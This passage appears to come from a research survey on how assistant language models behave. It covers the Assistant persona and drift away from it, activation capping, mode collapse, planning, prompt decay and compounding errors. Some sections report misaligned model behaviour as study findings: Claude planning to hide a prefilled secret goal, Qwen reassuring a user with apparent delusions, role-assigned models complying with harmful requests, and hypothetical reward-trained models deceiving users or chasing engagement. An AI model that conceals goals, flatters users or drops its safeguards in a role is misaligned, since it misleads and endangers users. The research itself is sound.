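If the Assistant is a character like any other, the model should use the same internal representations for it as for people in stories. Researchers can test this by breaking down a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into patterns called features, each of which is active on a recognizable kind of text. In Claude Opus 4.5, one feature is active both when the model fails to reveal information it has and on stories about people who conceal their thoughts.

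Some of these features affect behaviour. Wang and colleagues (2025) found one in GPT-4o that became more active after training made the model misaligned. Strengthening it artificially produced more misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it produced less. The same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, which suggests that the training drew on a type of character the model could already write. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from the base model may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make their theory look better supported than it is.

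Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, stopping mid-sentence after "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned to keep quiet about this goal, and then gave an ordinary, harmless answer.

An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about the dangers of AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal. The completion is therefore good evidence that the model fills gaps in the Assistant's character with what people have written about AIs. Because the opening presupposed a secret goal, the completion is no evidence that the model had one beforehand.

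### Where the Assistant sits inside a model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote instructions for 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five versions of the instructions, giving 1,200 replies per role. A second model discarded the replies that did not play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get one vector, or list of numbers, per role. They also averaged the activations over each model's normal replies.

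They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical roles, such as the bard, to businesslike ones, such as the reviewer. The models' normal replies lay 3% of the way in from the businesslike end. On the other main directions, they lay towards the middle.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis as the average activation for normal replies minus the average for the roles. Adding a multiple of this vector while a model writes pushes it towards the Assistant, and subtracting one pushes it away. When instructed to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named Alibaba, the company that developed it. When pushed away from the Assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. When pushed further, the models often wrote mystical, poetic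 prose.

The axis also affects base models, which supports the idea that post-training selects something already present in them. The researchers had two base models complete the phrase "My job is to". Pushing the models towards the Assistant along this axis made the completions describe therapists, consultants and similar helpers more often, and a religious purpose less often. The association with being an AI seems to come mainly from post-training.

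Lu and colleagues studied what moves a model along the axis by having other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Drift typically followed messages in which the user disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own processes, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

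The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The model's position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written, as one would expect if each message makes certain continuations likely. In one conversation, a user had instructed Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and a few ordinary requests for explanations brought it back towards the Assistant end of the axis.

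Drift from the Assistant makes harm more likely, though it does not always do harm. In one test, the first turn assigned a role and the second contained a harmful request. The further the first reply had moved from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since demons gave more harmful replies than angels even though both lie about equally far from the Assistant.

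In a longer simulated conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen had drifted from its Assistant persona, and it assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

Lu and colleagues could prevent much of this with a method called activation capping. If h is the vector of activations, v the axis (scaled to length one) and τ a minimum value, the method replaces h as follows:

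h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The angle brackets measure how far h extends in the direction of v. When that value is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, it leaves h unchanged. With τ set near the average for normal replies, the rate of harmful responses to prompts that assign a malicious role fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Because the formula changes h only in this one direction, this is good evidence that the axis plays a causal role.

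None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning, and the users were simulated. Real people may steer conversations differently. A single direction also describes a character only crudely. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the stored activations of a small Llama model playing a deadpan nurse with those from an anxious programming student. Replacing them in the early layers made the activations there closely resemble the student's, but the text contained none of her typical phrases. Replacing them in the middle layers did make the text sound like the student. The study tested only one pair of characters, with ten short replies per condition, but the result is a reason not to infer a model's character from its activations alone.

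### Narrower outputs

Post-training can also make a model's replies less varied. In selecting a character, it would be expected to rule out some replies, but many assistants that are equally helpful would tell different jokes. Preference training, which rewards the kinds of replies that people prefer, can favour the most conventional ones among them. (It can also affect calibration and encourage flattery, which later sections cover.)

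In a standard version, people compare replies, and a reward function r learns to predict their judgments. Training then raises the average reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. If p is the original distribution and training works perfectly, the new distribution q is:

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Unlike conditioning on a prompt, this changes the ratios between possible texts. A reply with a higher reward gains on its competitors.

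The trouble is that people's judgments have a bias of their own. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues from 2025, who found that annotators tend to prefer replies that base models already consider likely, even among equally correct ones. Suppose the reward consists of a reply's real quality, u, plus a bonus for being typical, α × log p(y | x). Substituting this into the formula gives:

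q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(x, y) / β)

Among replies of equal quality, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to β / (α + β), except that it applies to whole replies instead of single tokens. If α equals β, the temperature is 0.5, and a joke that was three times as likely as another, equally good one becomes nine times as likely. A reward function that predicted people's preferences perfectly would reproduce their bias, so collecting more judgments does not solve the problem.

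Researchers call an excessive loss of variety "mode collapse". It can also make what people write with these models less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Padmakumar and He found in the same year that essays written with InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, were less diverse in content.

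Post-training does not have to narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports experiments on training with example replies, without preferences. Depending on the model and the dataset, the trained models varied less or more than the text they were supposed to match. Training could bring the variety closer to the target whether it started too low or too high.

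Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called Verbalized Sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates with a request for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. The user, or a program, then draws one joke according to the stated probabilities. A plausible reason this helps is that a model typically answers a request for one joke with a famous one, but answers a request for five with a list of different jokes.

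The stated probabilities may not help much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with simply asking a model for all the answers it can give, using questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers per question, Verbalized Sampling as originally worded covered 89% of the possibilities with a small Llama model and 78% with GPT-4o. The plain request covered 92% with the Llama model and 93% with GPT-4o. Other methods change the training, including one listed in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) that keeps good but rare replies in the preference data.

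### Aims outside the character

A more basic objection is that training with rewards can produce behaviour that no author in the training corpus ever showed. Programs that start from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, without seeing any human games, so their play cannot come from imitating a character. Developers now use rewards on a large scale to train language models, which could give a model its own aims, separate from the Assistant's.

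Marks and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and describe a range of views about it. At one extreme, the model is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. People who hold this view often call it a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. At the other extreme, the model resembles an operating system or a simulation engine that has no aims, and any goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters.

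A possibility between these views is that a simple mechanism chooses among characters. If training rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The chatbot would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it. Deception could arise in the same way. If a developer trained a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to answer questions about them as a character whose knowledge ended in 2020, which would mislead people without any character telling a lie.

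Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect that the Assistant accounts for most goal-directed behaviour. The first is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has, although they note that the evidence is mixed. Models have struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their original training, but small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seem to have acquired new abilities from scratch. The second is that a base model can already write as people who pursue goals in all kinds of situations, and nearly all post-training rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show. Adapting this ability should be easier than building a separate source of goals.

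Some of their own findings show that a trained model is not simply a base model with a new prompt. In one experiment, a user's message described two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid, and said a coin flip would decide between them. The model then had to complete the user's sentence reporting the result. When heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant a request for help poisoning a city's water supply, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The bias appeared across 50 combinations of tasks, whereas the base model typically gave each side about 50%.

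The Assistant was not speaking in this experiment, so its preferences must somehow have influenced text outside its own turns. A believer in the shoggoth would say that the model itself has acquired the preferences. Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant's traits could also have spread to other characters, or that the model may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. All three explanations fit the result.

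The theory also doesn't easily explain mistakes that no person would make. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reached the right answer in its private reasoning, but answered no before correcting itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant but had contradictory information about it. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could be explained this way.

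Marks and colleagues are confident that the persona selection model captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but not that it is complete or will remain accurate. Developers greatly increased post-training in 2025, and the theory did not seem to them to predict behaviour any less well by the end of the year. They still think it could plausibly become much less useful as post-training grows, especially if developers train models for work unlike anything a human character does, such as running hundreds of factories at once.

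## What holds a long text together?

A model chooses one token at a time, yet it can write a long report whose conclusion answers the question in its introduction. Local coherence, in which each new piece of text fits what comes just before it, does not fully explain this, because a text can make sense from sentence to sentence and still wander. The connection between distant parts might come from a plan the model has formed, from the prompt, which stays in the context throughout, or from the text written so far. Experiments have found planning over short distances, and they suggest that much of the remaining coherence comes from the text already written.

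### An object nobody picked

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot in the first role will typically claim to have thought of something, but Shanahan and colleagues argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that it need not have chosen an object. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, the model names an object that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that answer, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Stafford's *"Yes, and" mode. Understanding language models as improv* quotes an account in which the game begins with a very large number of possible objects and each reply narrows them down.

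Suppose a model in a guessing game gives equal probability to a cat, a dog, a hammer and a spoon. If the first question is whether the object is alive, the model answers yes half the time. After a yes, only the cat and the dog fit, and it names each half the time. Each object is the answer in a quarter of all games, as if the model had picked one at random at the start. Nobody could detect the difference within a single game, but regenerating the last turn can reveal it, because a player who had chosen the cat at the start would name it every time.

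A person playing a guessing game can keep a random choice in memory, but a model that has written only "I've thought of something" has nowhere to store one. The only random step is the software's choice of each token, so two games with the same transcript leave the model in the same state, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose two secret words both fit the conversation so far, and the next question has a different correct answer for each. A model that sees only the conversation gives each answer the same probability whichever word is supposed to be the secret, so it cannot be reliably right in both cases. The theorem is slightly too strong as stated, since a model that arrived at the same word every time could answer correctly without storing anything. But the argument rules out a secret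 that varies from game to game and leaves no trace in anything the model can read.

The researchers tested this with Hangman, in which the model chooses a secret word and shows where the guessed letters occur in it. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, including the revealed word, and all of them fit the game so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the revealed word and reject the other four. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis.

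Each figure in the table is the percentage of 50 games that the model passed. "Nothing" means the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every turn, which Baldelli and colleagues describe as standard for chat interfaces. "Notes" means the model kept a short private text and rewrote it at each turn.

| Model | Hangman: nothing | Hangman: all reasoning | Hangman: notes | Patient: nothing | Patient: all reasoning | Patient: notes |
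|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

A chatbot can therefore keep a secret if it has somewhere to write it down. The notes were typically shorter than 100 tokens. Without them, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several different words in Hangman, as Shanahan and colleagues' example would suggest. But GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, including the word it had revealed in another branch.

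In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency to answer no. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in each conversation whether it was one particular number, with 200 conversations per number. If a model has fixed a number and answers accordingly, its rates of yes answers for the ten numbers should add up to one. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05.

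These models were not behaving like a player who had chosen a number. But a total of one would not prove that a model had chosen. A model with no fixed number that said yes to each number with the right probability would also reach one. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 came close, with a total of 1.09, mostly because it said yes to seven in about 60% of conversations. At a temperature of 0.1, it said yes to seven 90% of the time and the total was 0.99. This looks like a firm choice, but a model that favoured seven afresh each time would produce the same figures. (People also pick seven unusually often.)

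Contradictions are weak evidence that a model never chose an object. In a game with up to 250 questions about an object's size, weight and other properties, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 87% of trials. When Huang and colleagues told it the object at every step, it still did so in 79%, so most of the failures must have had another cause. Consistent answers don't show that a model chose something, either. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark that includes twenty questions, a model loses when its answers contradict one another. It could win without choosing a word, as long as it checked each new answer against the old ones.

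Writing out their working also helped models with a harder task, based on a magic trick. Huang and colleagues asked models to think of four numbers, set one aside partway through a series of shuffles and removals, and name the last number left, which should match the one set aside. The best model without written working succeeded in 26% of trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out its working, succeeded in all 150.

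### Planning ahead

Models may still be able to plan, even if they never chose an object. A random choice is lost unless the model writes it down, but a model can work out a plan from the context and look back at what it computed for earlier tokens. For example, after reading the first line of a rhyming couplet, it could find a good rhyme before starting the second.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a language model plans. First, an internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word. Second, the same representation must shape the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. Predicting a later word from the model's activations is not enough, because a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict several steps ahead without needing a plan.

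The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Hanna and Ameisen's summary, the researchers found features that represented the planned rhyme word. Altering these features changed both the rhyme word and the words leading up to it, which meets both conditions. "Rabbit" is the seventh word of its line, so the plan reached about six words ahead. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

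Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest test required looking only one word ahead. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

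When the researchers switched off the features for the planned noun in cases a model got right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied those features by five in cases it got wrong, the probability rose sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features did not have this effect. Results hardly changed in cases that called for "a", probably because "a" is the usual choice and needs no plan.

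Hanna and Ameisen found similar planning in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to work out the number 1 before it can choose "is" over "are". The model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but it is less plausible that "is 1" is a stored phrase.

Rhyming couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. The models completed 985 couplets, and the largest produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. In the larger models, features that signal the approaching end of a line became active partway through the second line. These features made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. The model had written most of the line before then with little sign of planning.

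To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but not in a way that prepared for it. When the researchers removed the last word and had the model finish the line while still pushing it towards the new sound, it rhymed about equally often after the altered words and after the original ones. The altered features met the first condition but not the second, which could partly be because the method identified only some of the features involved in rhyming.

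The larger models did show some planning over short phrases. In a few couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", became active shortly before the model wrote it. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while a model continued a children's story, the model sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word, such as "in the night". This happened more often in larger models but was rare in all of them.

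On this evidence, Qwen-3 plans a word or a short phrase ahead, while Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a line of verse. Size, training or both may explain the difference. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary text prediction puts little pressure on a model to plan, because training always supplies the correct earlier words, even after a bad guess. A model trained with rewards for its own complete answers must continue from the words it has already chosen, so it may face more pressure to plan. Current frontier models have had much more of this kind of training, and results from models with at most 14 billion parameters don't establish an upper limit on what frontier models can do.

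These experiments do not show that a model holds the outline of an essay in its activations, and it may not need to. The features for the end of a line show that a model can track its place in a familiar form, and a model that recognizes the middle of an essay can write what usually comes next. A reasoning model can also write an outline before it answers, which then becomes part of the context and influences every later token, just as the secret word did once the model had written it in its notes.

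### How long the prompt lasts

The prompt could hold a text together in the same way, but it makes up a smaller share of the context as the reply grows.

A prompt can affect a late token in two ways. The model may still be drawing on the prompt itself, in which case there should be a trace of it in the hidden state, the activations at the current token. Or the prompt may have influenced the earlier text, which now influences the next token. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, separated the two by giving a model two different prompts, each followed by the same passage written by a person. Since the passage is identical, any remaining difference between the hidden states must come from the prompts. (The title refers to black holes, which retain only a few properties of whatever formed them.)

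The difference shrank roughly as a power of t, the number of tokens since the prompt:

difference ∝ t^(−α)

In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first few layers. At these rates, the difference at 1,024 tokens after the prompt is 5 to 10% of its size at 16 tokens. Prompts that differed in one word lost their influence at almost the same rate as prompts with nothing in common, although the difference between unrelated prompts presumably starts out larger.

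The main cause seems to be dilution. At each token, a transformer takes weighted averages of information from the tokens so far, and the weights, called attention, sum to one. If the model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of 30 tokens would receive half of it after another 30 tokens and 3% after another 970. This alone would give an α close to 1 at long distances. The decay is slower because later tokens absorb some information from the prompt and pass it on, which Xiang calls relay. Untrained networks relay a lot, and their α is only about 0.2 to 0.5 in most layers. Training weakens the relay, so the prompt's influence decays faster in a trained model than in an untrained one.

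Xiang tested this explanation by increasing the attention to the prompt as the text grew longer. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost to the start of the passage lowered it only to 0.53. The boost to the prompt also made the model worse at predicting the passage, which was unrelated to the prompt.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the difference in the final layer of a network with L layers, for a prompt of P tokens:

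difference ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

For very large t, 1/t dominates and the limit goes to zero. But the constant C is so large for trained networks that the limit doesn't constrain the model at the lengths Xiang measured. For a 30-token prompt to Pythia-160m, it would start to do so only after hundreds of millions of tokens, and the measurements stop at about 2,000. The exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 are therefore purely experimental findings.

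To test which differences between prompts remain detectable in the written text, Xiang let two small models write freely after different prompts and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed only in a detail, the phrasing or the genre. It could still identify the prompt's language, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing.

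Yet the hidden state did not retain the prompt's language much better than it retained a single changed word. The language persisted because the model started in it and then kept continuing its own text, which is also how mistakes can persist. Even so, between 4 and 11 of every 32 texts by the Qwen model switched language partway through.

This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the models have at most 1.5 billion parameters. The test of free writing used only three hand-written scenes, and the classifier only counted tokens in windows of 8 or 32, so a more careful reader might have recognized the genre. In the main measurements, the passages were also unrelated to the prompts, so attending to the prompts would have helped the models little. A preliminary test with the model's own text gave similar rates of decay. But the prompt never leaves the context, and a later question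 about it can presumably draw the model's attention back to it.

Xiang cites a 2026 study by Marklová and colleagues that found a similar result. The study kept a generated text fixed and recalculated its probability under different prompts. The choice of prompt mattered less and less as the text went on. This method measures the prompt's effect on the model's predictions, which is closer to what a user would notice than a difference between hidden states.

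Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2024 that chatbots followed their developers' instructions less closely after a few rounds of dialogue. According to Xiang, they too attributed this to fading attention. The instructions also compete with the user's messages. Lu and colleagues found that how far a model drifted from the Assistant persona depended heavily on the user's latest message.

Some instructions probably last longer than others. "Answer in French" affects every sentence, and each French sentence makes the next one more likely to be in French. A rule never to reveal a phone number gets no such reinforcement from the earlier text. It may not matter until the fiftieth message, and then it works only if the model attends to it.

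Even the French instruction could fail when the user kept writing in English. Xiang gave it to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, in 32 conversations of eight turns each, and 78% stayed in French throughout. Boosting attention to the instruction raised this to between 84 and 91%, but the improvement was too small to be conclusive with so few conversations. In a separate test, in which the model wrote one long text, a boost made it much more likely to start writing about the instruction itself.

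## Why do early mistakes lead to more mistakes?

A model's earlier output affects what it writes next, which researchers call self-conditioning. This helps the model keep a long reply in French, but it also means that after making a mistake, the model is continuing a text that contains one, and texts with one mistake often contain more.

### A date drawn at random

Suppose somebody asks when a small bridge opened. Given only the question, the probability that the answer comes from an expert is 0.3. An expert would give an exact date with probability 0.9, and a non-expert would give one with probability 0.2. The probability of an exact date is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

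If the model happens to write a date, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the writer is an expert to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The model has gained no information about the bridge, so if the training text never mentioned the opening, the date is probably wrong. Yet the rest of the reply will tend to read like an expert's, with more exact details and fewer doubts. A second detail with the same probabilities would raise the chance of an expert writer to 0.90.

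If the model had drawn a vaguer answer, the probability of an expert would have dropped to 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05. The average over both cases is still 0.3, so the model does not favour experts overall, but a random draw moves each single reply towards or away from an expert.

As a prediction about text, 0.66 is correct, because experts wrote about two thirds of the documents that ask this question and then give an exact date. Predicting this way is also right for fiction, where a character who sounds like an expert in the first line should still sound like one in the tenth. It becomes a problem when a reader takes the reply as information about the bridge.

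### Observing a statement and producing one

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, gave a formal account of this problem. Write θ for the hidden facts, such as whether the author is an expert, and a for a statement or action. A reader who observes a should update on it. A system that produced a without knowing θ should not:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ)

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

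In the theory of causality, do(a) means that something set a from outside, so a no longer depends on θ. In the bridge example, P(expert | date) is 0.66 but P(expert | do(date)) is 0.3.

Ortega and colleagues' simplest illustration has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who always knows where the prize is. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random. But in the recordings, the chosen box always held the prize, so the model predicts with certainty that it will win, when the right probability is one half. They call this error a self-delusion.

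In a second example, there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that treats its own plays as evidence multiplies the odds that a machine is the best by six whenever it plays that machine. A loss divides those odds by only three, so they double even when the model plays the machine and loses.

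Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds with this flaw, and the model settled on the wrong machine in two of them. In one, it played the same bad machine 19 times and won five times. When they treated the model's plays as interventions in three other runs, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

A model should treat the user's tokens as evidence about facts it cannot see, but not its own tokens, which are interventions. Training on ordinary documents does not teach a model this distinction, because other people wrote all the text in them. According to Ortega and colleagues, this matters a great deal when the rest of the context leaves the hidden facts ambiguous, but little when it already settles them. They propose having an expert demonstrate what to write after the model's own words, which a fixed collection of documents cannot supply. Training with rewards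 uses the model's own output, so it could in principle teach a model to rely less on what it has already written.

### Snowballing

The first well-known experiments on how chatbots' early mistakes lead to more are in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The models had to say whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

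GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98% of the time. A transformer does a limited amount of computation per token, and theoretical results suggest that it is too little to solve large problems of the first and third kinds in one go. The first word was therefore often a guess, and the models then justified it. GPT-4 declared that 9677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745. (It is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685.)

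The researchers then opened a new conversation and asked each model about the false claims in its own explanations. GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. So the models usually had the knowledge to avoid these claims, but wrote them anyway to support an answer they had already given. However, the right reply to most of these checks was "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well.

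GPT-4 answered only 17% of the original questions correctly, and ChatGPT 40%. These scores are a poor measure of ability, since all 500 questions of each type had the same correct answer and a model biased toward the other answer could get nearly all of them wrong. Adding "Let's think step by step", which put the reasoning before the answer, reduced errors to zero for the senators, at most 10% for the primes and at most 30% for the flights. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning nearly always included a claim that it rejected in a separate conversation. A false step early in the reasoning could have the same effect as a false "Yes".

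### Errors in the history

Long tasks give a model more chances to build on its own errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

Most of the models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn. But by turn 15, the best of the first group tested, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though the researchers counted a correct addition to a wrong total as correct.

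To test whether the models were failing only because the context was long, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so greater size had largely solved the problem of length. But even the largest models did worse as the share of wrong answers rose.

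The Bayesian account predicts that early mistakes make later ones more likely. Suppose 95% of the sources of this kind of text are careful and get 1% of their sums wrong, while the other 5% are careless and get half of them wrong. The first sum then has a 3.5% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the probability that the source is careless rises from 5% to 72%, and the next sum has a 37% chance of being wrong. It takes about six correct answers in a row to cancel out the effect of that one error.

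*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) suggests a similar explanation for mistakes in the last digit of long results. The models predicted this digit more accurately when the earlier digits were correct, although calculating the last digit of a sum or product doesn't require the others. A model may detect that its output is wrong and continue as if the task were to produce wrong output.

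Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Sinha and colleagues' test. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. The researchers suggest that training with rewards may have made these models favor correct results over likely continuations. Another possible reason they give is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not help in the same way, and asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

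### Wrong drafts

A model reasons less well when its prompt contains a mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, along with one or two wrong solutions. They told the models to check each wrong solution before writing a new one. The wrong solutions came from strong open models, and the problems were ones that those models solved on some attempts and failed on others.

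The table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems from two mathematics competitions, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, one wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94 | 90 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 82 | 91 | 85 |
| Nemotron 32B | 78 | 62 | 80 | 65 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67 | 55 | 61 | 49 |
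| Qwen3 32B | 55 | 31 | 50 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 52 | 19 | 59 | 21 |

The two proprietary models lost little, but these columns cover only 34 problems in total, so it is hard to tell how much of their loss is real. The open models typically lost 10 to 20 percentage points, and GPT-OSS 20B lost far more.

A wrong draft also influenced how the models tried to solve a problem. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the researchers could measure how similar two solutions were by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. When given a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions more similar to that draft than the ones they wrote without seeing it.

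Even when the models were told that the draft was wrong, their accuracy still fell considerably on most of the benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues separately examined the attempts in which a model had itself correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these attempts the Nemotron models recovered, and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS 20B did not. On AIME 2024 it solved 52% of the problems without a draft, 17.5% with one, and 28.5% after correctly rejecting the draft. A model probably finds it easier to spot an error in a problem it can solve, so the last figure may overstate how well GPT-OSS 20B does after rejecting a draft.

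A rejected draft stays in the context, where its steps make similar steps more likely. This is a problem for any system that has a model repeatedly revise its own answer. GPT-OSS 20B gradually became less accurate when it revised its answers this way, but its accuracy rose when it solved each problem several times from scratch and took the most common answer.

Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. When the context contained a wrong draft, the training raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 17.5% to 40.6%, but raised its score on AIME 2025 only from 18.8% to 20.7%. The trained model also made worse use of correct drafts.

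### Repeated answers

The number of earlier mistakes also matters. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) invented conversations in which the user repeats a question several times and the assistant gives the same wrong answer each time. They picked the wrong answer at random from the options of a multiple-choice question, so it was not necessarily one the model was likely to choose.

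Three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters took six multiple-choice tests under these conditions. Averaged over the tests, their performance fell by 10 to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24 to 62% after five. When seven open models answered difficult science questions after a wrong answer had been repeated ten times in the context, at least three quarters of each model's wrong choices matched that answer. Random choice among the three wrong options would match it a third of the time.

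The models' answers also became less varied, although the models had no new evidence for them. Entropy, which measures this variety, is 2 bits if a model spreads its answers evenly over four options and zero if it always gives the same answer. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, entropy fell from 0.86 bits with no earlier answers in the context to 0.46 after two wrong ones, 0.20 after five and zero after ten. It fell in all seven models, and correct answers in the context lowered it as well.

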